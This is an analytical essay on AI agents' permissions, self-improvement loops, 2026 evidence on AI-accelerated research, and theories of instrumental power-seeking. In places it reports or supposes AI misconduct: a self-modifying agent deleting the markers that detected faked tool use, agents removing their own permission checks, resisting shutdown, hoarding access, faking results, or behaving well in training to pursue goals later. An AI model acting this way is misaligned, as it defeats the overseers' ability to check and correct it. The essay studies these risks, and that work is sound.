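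Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means the fewest permissions or the least authority, and they call the difference "enormous". The office agent has only three permissions, but one of them lets it email anybody. Restricting its email to the four members of the budget team would leave it with the same three tools but far less authority.

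Permissions alone rule out very little for an agent that can email anyone, but an intermediary program can rule out more if its code reliably rejects certain requests. For instance, the booking program could require the manager to confirm each reservation in a separate app that the agent can't use. The agent could still request Room 4, but it couldn't book it alone.

People are less predictable than such a program. An administrator can look up which systems each member of the budget team has permission to change, but can only estimate what they would agree to do if they got a polite email from the manager's address. Team members might also knowingly give the agent more access, and then its permissions would no longer be fixed.

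## Is a system limited by what its makers put into it?

An agent can achieve more by becoming more skilful, even if its permissions stay the same. One of the oldest claims about computers seems to rule this out. According to this claim, which is partly correct, a machine only carries out its makers' orders, so it can never do more than they put into it.

### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against exaggerating its powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She still expected it to advance science, because, in the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she predicted that putting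 formulas into a form the engine can use would give new insight into the subjects they belong to.

Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to expect originality from the Analytical Engine. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that could think for itself, if such a machine is possible. Turing also doubted that people are so different, since nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught.

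Turing's best-known reply is that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, which makes it a weak argument. A better example, elsewhere in the paper, is a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. Someone who had the program could predict it by working through every step, but that amounts to running the program by hand. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

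He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This fairly describes today's language models. Engineers write the training procedure, the procedure sets billions of numbers called weights, and nobody knows what most of the weights do.

Turing argued that a machine can learn even though its fixed rules already describe how it will react to everything that could happen to it. The fixed rules, which he compared to the Constitution of the United States, govern how other, temporary rules change. In an AI agent, the software that runs the model can stay the same for months while the agent's notes, and the programs it has written for itself, change every day.

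### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, two scientists debated the same claim in the journal *Science*. One was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a program that played checkers.

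The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights would have best separated its past wins from its losses, then resumed with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

That man was Arthur Samuel of IBM, and he disagreed with Wiener. In his reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

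Samuel is right that a computer's output follows from its program and its input, if random numbers count as input and the hardware works. But it doesn't follow that the programmer can foresee the output or match the program's performance. Samuel chose the factors and the method of adjusting their weights, but the weights came from the games, and with them the program played far better than he did. An essay in an anthology from Creative Computing (1977) rejects the same inference. It accepts that a program determines what a computer will do, but points out that a program can diagnose its own failures and make changes to do better next time. The programmer may be less capable than such a program and unable to predict what it will do.

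Samuel's design did limit the program in one respect. According to Wiener, it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because it used the same strategy throughout the game, and that strategy suited a crowded board.

Wiener also exaggerated when he wrote that such machines escape from their makers' "completely effective control", because Samuel could lose every game and still switch the computer off. Wiener's argument about time is stronger. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner could stop it at any time but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

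Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in comments on a 1952 paper of Wiener's. He still thought Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and called them an "almost paranoid obsession". But he also noted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's 1952 expectations, particularly in handling information, and he predicted that they would enter many of the fields Wiener had thought closed to them. Wiener was one of the best-informed people of the time, yet he had set the limits of computers much too low, and a machine can exceed such limits without having a will of its own.

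### How much information can come out?

Samuel's "nothing comes out which has not been put in" has an exact counterpart in mathematics. Choose a programming language, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Then

K(output) ≤ K(program, input) + c

The proof adds the instruction "run this program on this input and print the result" to the shortest description of the program and its input. Together they are a complete description of the output, so the shortest description of the output can't be longer than the two combined. The constant c is the length of the instruction, which is the same for every program and input.

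This limits how much information an output contains, but not how useful it is or how hard it was to find. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi. A short program could also play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. By this measure, a perfect chess player contains very little information, possibly less than a bad one with many peculiar habits. Nobody has a perfect player because no computer could finish the calculation.

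AlphaZero shows how far a program can get in a practical amount of time. Its makers supplied the rules of chess, a neural network design and a learning procedure, and the program learned the rest in hours of play against itself. The inequality still holds, since the trained network contains no more information than the code and the random numbers used in training, plus a constant. But the inequality gave no reason to expect that the program would play worse than a human champion.

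The bound is more useful for secrets. A related result is that an output can't contain more information about an outside fact than the program and input already contain, apart from a small correction. Suppose the company protects a file with a random 128-bit key, and nothing about the key ever enters the office agent's sandbox. The agent's model then has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing the key in one attempt, or about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion, however clever it is.

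Other secrets are only hard to calculate. In RSA encryption, anyone may see the public key, which includes the product of two large prime numbers. Whoever can work out the two primes can work out the private key. The information needed to work out the private key is therefore public, and the key stays secret because nobody has a fast enough way to factor the product. A more skilful system could work out the key without any new input.

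For most agents the bound rules out very little in practice, because their input comes from the world. Every gigabyte an agent reads can raise the bound by up to eight billion bits. The office agent receives calendar entries and the results of programs it runs, none of which its makers wrote. Before the company used its model, the model had also learned from far more text than any of the makers could have read. So what the makers put in is only a small part of the program and input.

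### How a fixed model gains ability

A language model's weights don't change in ordinary use, but the same model can do more when it has tools, memory or more time to reason.

A model can use tools for work that it does badly. For example, a model that makes mistakes when multiplying two twenty-digit numbers can write one line of code to multiply them and run it in a sandbox.

Longer reasoning helps because a standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each word or part of a word it produces. A model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into that amount, but if it writes down intermediate results first, it can read and build on them, so the total computing grows with the length of its notes.

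Memory lets a system use results from one task in another. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described Dream-RSI, a system in which agents build simulators from records of their earlier explorations. The agents can then try thousands of search strategies in the simulators without repeating every expensive experiment, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*.

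A system can also just try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a test reliably recognises a correct solution, its chance of success after n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in fifty attempts 92 percent of the time. Repeated attempts improve the system without improving the model, but they use fifty times as much computing.

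All these gains depend on permissions the agent already has, such as permission to run code, save notes or use computing time. An owner can limit the gains by limiting those permissions. But a test of the model with no tools and only one attempt at each problem may seriously underestimate what the agent can do.

### What self-modification requires

Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine could help to write its own programs and change them after observing its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". An AI system could change four things, and each would require different permissions.

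| What changes | What the system must be allowed to do |
|---|---|
| Its instructions or memory | Write to a file that the scaffold later shows to the model |
| Its scaffold | Edit the program that runs the agent, and get it restarted |
| Its weights | Read the weights, run a training program on suitable chips, and replace the version in use |
| Its successor | Contribute code, data or experiments to the training of another model |

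The office agent has none of these permissions. Its sandbox keeps nothing from one task to the next, and its model probably runs on the supplier's machines, where the agent can't change the weights. If the manager gave it a memory, the agent could save advice for later tasks, such as "the secretary answers fastest before nine". That would make it a little better at its job with the same three tools.

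Changing the scaffold is riskier if the scaffold also enforces the agent's permissions. Suppose a company lets a programming agent edit its own scaffold so that it can search files faster. If the scaffold also contains the code that blocks forbidden tool calls, the agent can remove that code. The company meant to let the agent become more skilled, but has also let it expand its permissions. The company can avoid this by putting the checks where the agent can't change them, such as in the mail service.

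Replacing the weights takes the most resources. An agent that runs on a downloaded model could in principle retrain it, but it would need access to the model's files and a lot of computing power.

An agent can help build its successor without permission to change itself. At AI companies, agents already write code for the next model and submit it for review, while people decide whether to use the code and whether to train the model.

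### Propose, test, keep

Most systems that improve themselves, or other programs, use some version of the same loop:

1. Software measures how well the current version does on a set of test tasks.
2. A model reads the current version, and often a record of its failures, and proposes a change.
3. Software builds the changed version and runs it in a sandbox on the test tasks.
4. If the score is good enough, the software keeps the new version.
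5. The new version helps to make the next proposal.

Without the last step, this is ordinary optimisation. With it, a better version may also be better at finding improvements.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, started with a short program that used a language model to generate several candidate improvements to some code and returned the one with the best score. The researchers then had the program improve its own code in the same way, without changing the model's weights. With GPT-4 as the model, later versions did better on new tasks, and the search methods GPT-4 proposed included genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the program got worse on average, so the loop doesn't work unless the model is good enough at proposing changes.

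The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), applied the loop to a whole coding agent. It kept an archive of past versions instead of only the best one, so that a mediocre version could still lead to a good one. After 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other improvements, the agent gained better tools for editing files and began producing several solutions and choosing between them.

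In comparison runs, the agent improved less when the original version proposed all the changes, which suggests that the last step of the loop helped. But one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Newer models from the same year scored above 50 percent with simple scaffolds, so replacing the model would have helped at least as much as two weeks of self-modification.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a similar loop to improve algorithms, including some that the company uses to train its Gemini models. Playtech reports that AlphaEvolve made one program for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in training, 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

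### Why the loop slows down

Those two AlphaEvolve figures show why a large improvement to one part can be a small improvement to the whole. If a part takes up a share s of the total time, and someone makes it k times as fast, the new total is

1 − s + s/k

of the old one. For a 23 percent speed-up to save 1 percent, the multiplication program must have taken up about 5 percent of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5 percent, and the next gain has to come from somewhere else.

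The loop also depends on its test. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are real improvements. The test passes all 50, but it also wrongly passes 5 percent of the other 950, or about 48 changes. Nearly half of the changes the loop keeps are useless or harmful. If the easy improvements run out and only 10 in 1,000 proposals are real, the same test passes about 50 bad changes along with the 10 good ones. As improvements become rarer, the test has to become more accurate to keep the share of bad changes from rising.

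A system can also improve its score without improving its work. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a coding agent from pretending to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. The researchers noticed because they could read the changed code. Such problems are harder to notice when nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good result, as with choosing a research direction. This may partly explain the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between AI's progress on tasks with easily verified results and its progress on open-ended work.

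Computing time is the third constraint. Each proposal needs at least one test, and a convincing test of a new way to train large models may require a long and expensive training run. Generating ideas costs a company much less than finding out which ones work. Pinker makes a similar point about clinical trials and particle accelerators.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026, the most important evidence about recursive self-improvement came from AI companies using their current models to build the next ones, although people still did much of the work.

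OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on what agents can do in this work. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

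At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing and 40 percent of its staff. The researchers clearly value the agents highly, but one who saves three hours on code may still have to wait a week for an experiment, so none of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

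Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The finding drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. According to figures from the report cited in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

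The lab's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is almost 30 percent faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about half a year of data since April, the index fits a moderate speed-up as well as no speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more investment and computing, not to help from AI.

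In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to faster development and better models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026). He also said that much of the improvement came from investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no great sudden change (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

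Both statements may be true. The interview came after the release of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, so AI may have helped more with Neon than with Argon. AI could also contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, if each improvement takes more work than the last and the lab needs the agents' help just to keep its old pace.

The October report is better evidence of the size of the effect than Kavukcuoglu's account, because it includes measurements and he was also promoting his company's products. But the measurements are already slightly out of date, and they couldn't have detected a modest change. Most likely, AI made a real contribution to Google's progress in 2026 but by October hadn't sped up research enough to show clearly in the results.

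The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Xataka reports that AI writes over 80 percent of the code at Anthropic. If coding had been the main constraint on research, a share this high should have made research obviously faster.

Expectations go well beyond what these measurements show. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but less understanding of how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a workshop held a year earlier, where experts disagreed about the same question. Some saw the use of AI in research as a step towards rapid acceleration, and others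 saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from each neutron dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", so that one idea would lead to more and more ideas. He said the comparison was not an argument. The figures from 2026 show that AI can help to improve AI, but not whether such gains would keep producing further gains indefinitely.

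### Skill and permission

Making a system more skilful does not give it more permissions. If the office agent's supplier replaces its model with a much better one, the agent still has the same three permissions. The same is true if the agent improves itself, unless it can change the software that enforces its permissions. Even AI that helps to build its successor depends on people to approve the code, provide the chips and release the result. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of this process because of the risk of losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

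But the new model can do more with those permissions. It can write more persuasive emails, is more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox, and may infer from a series of calendar entries that the company is about to buy a competitor.

Whether an earlier safety review still holds therefore depends on what the reviewer relied on. An agent can't exceed Miller and Shapiro's cautious bound, however skilled it becomes, because that bound assumes nothing about behaviour. Their tighter bound may no longer hold, because a new model may behave differently. A cap of twenty emails a day works equally well for any model, as long as the software enforces it. If the reviewer judged the sandbox safe because the agent wasn't good enough to break out, that judgement applies only to the model tested, and the supplier may replace that model without the manager noticing.

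## Why would a system try to gain more power than it was given?

An agent that is able to get past its limits may still never try. The best-known reason to expect it to try is that more power helps with almost any goal. A competing explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, so they learn to get around whatever is in the way, including limits. The two explanations predict different behaviour and suggest different remedies.

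### Useful for almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, he expected a chess-playing robot built without special precautions to resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

A robot with the goal of playing chess has reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play while it is off. It also has reason to copy itself, so that a copy can go on playing if the original breaks, and to get more computing time, so that it can examine more moves. The robot doesn't need to dislike people or value power for its own sake. Omohundro (2009) adds in *AGI-08 Talk* that software barriers wouldn't stop such a system from improving itself, because it would treat them as "problems to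 solve".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental ones: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power to the list. Bostrom combined this idea with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. If both ideas are right, people could predict that a system would seek resources without knowing its final goal.

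Bostrom argues that because these things would help an agent, many agents will pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to develop new technology. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support that reasoning.

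### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the idea a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A simple example illustrates their reasoning.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay forever. The second lets the agent pick any of three end states. Each end state has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows all four rewards and wants the highest.

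A tie has probability zero, so one of the four end states is best, and each is equally likely to be that one. Three of them are behind the second door, so the best end state is there with probability 3/4. With *n* end states behind the second door, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1). If the first door means being switched off and the second leaves 999 possible futures open, the agent will avoid being switched off 99.9 percent of the time, even though being off is as likely to be best as any other single outcome.

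Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to any assignment of rewards to states, whether or not the rewards were drawn independently. Suppose that one option lets the agent end up in every state the other does, apart from a relabelling of states, and possibly in more. Then, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger option as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs each shuffling that favours the smaller option with one that favours the larger, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

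The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which is the best possible strategy for its rewards.
- It cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, so gains and losses along the way don't matter.
- The long-run outcomes of the two options don't overlap with each other or with those of any further option.

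An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many states in which it could remain. Turner and colleagues conclude that under these conditions optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In an example with four states where the agent can remain, one of which is shutdown, at least three-quarters of the shufflings favour avoiding shutdown, whereas the earlier result guaranteed at least half. They also extended the theory to agents that don't find the best strategy. In the toy case, an agent that picks at random from the end states it considers good enough also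 chooses the second door with probability 3/4, because its method favours no end state over another.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

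Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is different from power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from other agents.

### Are trained goals like random draws?

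The theorem counts possible rewards, but it doesn't describe how a trained system comes to have one goal rather than another. Developers try to choose good tasks, examples and scores. The reward in training is also a number that software uses to adjust the model's weights, and the trained model doesn't necessarily aim for it.

The result of the toy case can reverse if even one reward is not random. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and training reliably gives the end state behind the first door a reward of 0.9, while the other three rewards remain random. The first door is now best whenever all three are below 0.9, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent. But if there are 999 end states with random rewards behind the second door, at least one will almost certainly beat 0.9. The result then depends on whether a thousand possible futures give the agent a thousand separate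 chances of finding something better.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that a system is likely to seek power just because most possible goals would favour it. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling the values he places on these options would rank a crime first. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make a decent person much more likely to commit one. His values aren't independent of each other, because the upbringing that put him off robbery also put him off murder.

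Thorstad makes a related point by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it. Engineers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. The toy case shows the same weakness, because the probability of choosing the second door falls from 3/4 to 1/2 if a single draw sets the reward for all three end states behind it.

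This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that trained goals will be safe. Thorstad's evidence that they will be is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do over months of work with real access to laboratories.

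Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument by using random goals to represent our ignorance of what future agents will want, not to describe their real goals. Tarsney accepts that these agents may have values that make them uninterested in power. But if most possible goals favour seeking power, developers need evidence that training has produced one of the others. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people.

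### When is power worth the cost?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds only weak support for Bostrom's conclusion. In Gallow's model, an agent can care about how it gets a result as well as about the result itself, so random desires are equally likely to favour either action in a one-off choice between two. An agent calculating the digits of pi might want to take humanity's resources for the calculation, or might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to get them.

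In more complicated choices, Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to prefer actions that leave less to chance, to keep their present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. The last tendency agrees with the toy case. If an agent can take only one prize from a long series, and each day must take that day's prize or wait, it will probably wait on the first day because a better prize is likely to come.

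But the option that leaves an agent more choices may also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Since most of the possible plans begin with roulette, an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play. Philosophers also dispute the claim that agents will tend to keep their present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

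Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

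Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth should take the first power, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second power, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1 in 9 under the first. Which of these powers is greater, and which one an agent will choose, therefore depends on its goals.

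The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. Whether it should try depends on the odds. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0 because someone shuts it down, and staying within its limits is worth *v*. If the chance of success is *p*, trying is worthwhile only if

*p* > *v*

An agent that can get 95 percent of what it wants within its limits would need a better than 95 percent chance of success before trying to exceed them was worthwhile. An agent whose limits leave it with almost nothing might try even with a very small chance of success. Owners can therefore weaken the motive by making such attempts less likely to succeed and by making permitted work a good way for the agent to achieve its goal.

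Tarsney concludes that the argument may predict little in a world like today's, where no one can hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky. It predicts more if an AI system becomes capable enough to have a good chance of gaining such power. The dispute therefore depends partly on who controls factories, money and computing, as Pinker says and as Narayanan and Kapoor also say. But the risk and effort of an attempt protect people better against large seizures of power than against small ones. If the office agent comes across a forgotten key to the company's inbox, keeping a copy may involve almost no risk or effort.

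A catastrophe requires more than AI agents occasionally gaining a little power. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that they would resist shutdown isn't enough, because an agent might resist in order to go on helping people. Resistance also explains only how a dangerous plan could continue, not why the agent would have one.

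An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each would give way to anyone who suggested something different, so each has complete power over the pizza. Once they want different things and stop giving way, one person's power comes at the expense of the others'. So an agent's power becomes more of a threat to people as its goals diverge from theirs.

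### Does the goal extend beyond the task?

Omohundro's robot has the goal of playing chess indefinitely, so switching it off at any point prevents it from pursuing that goal further. The office agent's task ends when the team knows the time of the meeting. If its only goal is to send that email by noon, switching it off at five past doesn't affect that goal.

The mathematical result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose each door in the toy case opens first onto a hall with its own random reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the two halls and chooses each door half the time, regardless of how many end states lie beyond it. Turner and colleagues observe the same effect in their model when the discount factor γ is zero.

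A short task weakens the motive to gain power but may not remove it. An agent that wants to be certain its email arrived could check again and again, and might use more computing time as a result. Each check adds less certainty than the last, so even a small penalty for each check should be enough to stop it.

Long or open-ended tasks are a bigger problem than short ones. "Keep my calendar in order" has no natural end, and an agent that has to run a project for a year has a reason to keep itself running until the year is over. The model may also have acquired goals in training that differ from the task in the prompt, so a deadline in the instructions limits its motive to gain power only if it has no longer-term goal of its own.

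### Limits as obstacles

Training could also teach an agent to cross limits without giving it any wish for power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a model is training on a task that needs a program missing from its environment. In 90 of 100 attempts the model gives up, and in the other ten it finds the program elsewhere and finishes the task. The training software rewards only those ten. After many tasks like this, the model becomes persistent and resourceful, as its makers want. But some of the obstacles in its later work will have been put there on purpose. If its score in training never depended on whether a tool was broken or forbidden, the model may not have learned to treat the two differently.

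Thorstad's examples of simpler systems show how training can reward the wrong thing. In one, researchers rewarded a system for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This improved its score, and gaining power played no part.

These two explanations predict different behaviour in several situations:

| Situation | The agent seeks power for a longer-term goal | Training taught the agent to get past obstacles |
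|---|---|---|
| The task is easy within its limits | May still take extra access if this is cheap and safe | Stays within its limits, because nothing is in the way |
| A limit blocks the task | Crosses the limit if the expected gain is worth the risk | Looks for a way round that particular limit |
| The task is impossible | Has little reason to keep trying, but may take access that would be useful later | Tries one method after another, and may fake a result |
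| The task is over | Keeps the access it gained, and may hide it | Has no further use for the access |

A single case in which an agent gets round a block to finish its work doesn't show whether it was seeking power or only trying to complete the task. A better test would be to give the agent an easy task and leave a password where it can find it, because an agent that is only trying to finish the task has no use for the password. Even then, an agent that ignores the password might be waiting for a better opportunity or might have recognised the test.

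The remedy also depends on the cause. If the cause is a habit of getting past obstacles, developers can include deliberate limits in training, penalise the model for crossing them, and reward it for reporting that it can't finish a task. But a penalty that applies only when software detects the crossing may teach the model to avoid detection. If the cause is a longer-term goal, these rewards and penalties would be less reliable, because the model may behave well in training so that it can pursue the goal later.

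A habit could also turn into something closer to a wish for power. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Later, when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests. An agent that gets higher scores whenever it gains more access might come to collect access in the same way, though no argument here shows that a modern language model would.

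An agent that deletes a safeguard to finish a report can do the company as much immediate damage as one that deletes it to gain power.

### Designs that remove the motive

One approach is to give a system an aversion to gaining power or changing itself. Omohundro thinks this wouldn't work, because a system with an aversion to editing its own code might build a second system to make the changes. This objection applies to an aversion that covers only the system's own actions. A system averse to the changes themselves, whoever makes them, would have no reason to build the second one. But it is hard to train an aversion that broad and to check that it holds in new situations.

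In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed building many narrow services instead of general-purpose agents, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. For the budget meeting, one service would find the free hours and another would draft the email, and the manager would decide when to use each. Neither would have a goal after it returned its answer. Drexler argued that such services could together be as capable as a superintelligence, and could automate the development of new services, without forming a single agent with goals of its own.

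The main objection is that somebody has to connect the services. If the manager asks another program to choose which service to call, check the result and repeat this until the meeting is arranged, that program is an agent again. Companies also have commercial reasons to build such a program. Drexler's proposal shows that great capability doesn't require a system with long-term goals, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one.

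In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that explain the evidence, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system would have no goals of its own and wouldn't try to please anyone. It could help scientists, or act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

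But a user could make such a system part of an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carrying out the action, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could automate this. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the loop as a whole would pursue the user's goal. If more computing or access made success more probable, the predictor's output would correctly reflect that.

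## Do AI agents stay within the powers they are given?

AI agents do not reliably stay within the powers they are given. An agent can overstep by using a broad permission it already holds when a narrower one would do, or by taking access that nobody gave it, such as another person's password. Researchers have measured the first behavior in controlled tests with hundreds of tasks. Evidence of the second comes mostly from incidents, many of which the companies involved chose to publish. These incidents are good evidence that agents take such access, but poor evidence of how often they do.

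### Choosing a broader tool than the task needs

Suppose the office agent has two tools that can check when the manager is free. One reads only the calendar, and the other searches the calendar, email and files together. Either would find a free hour, but under least privilege the agent should use the first.

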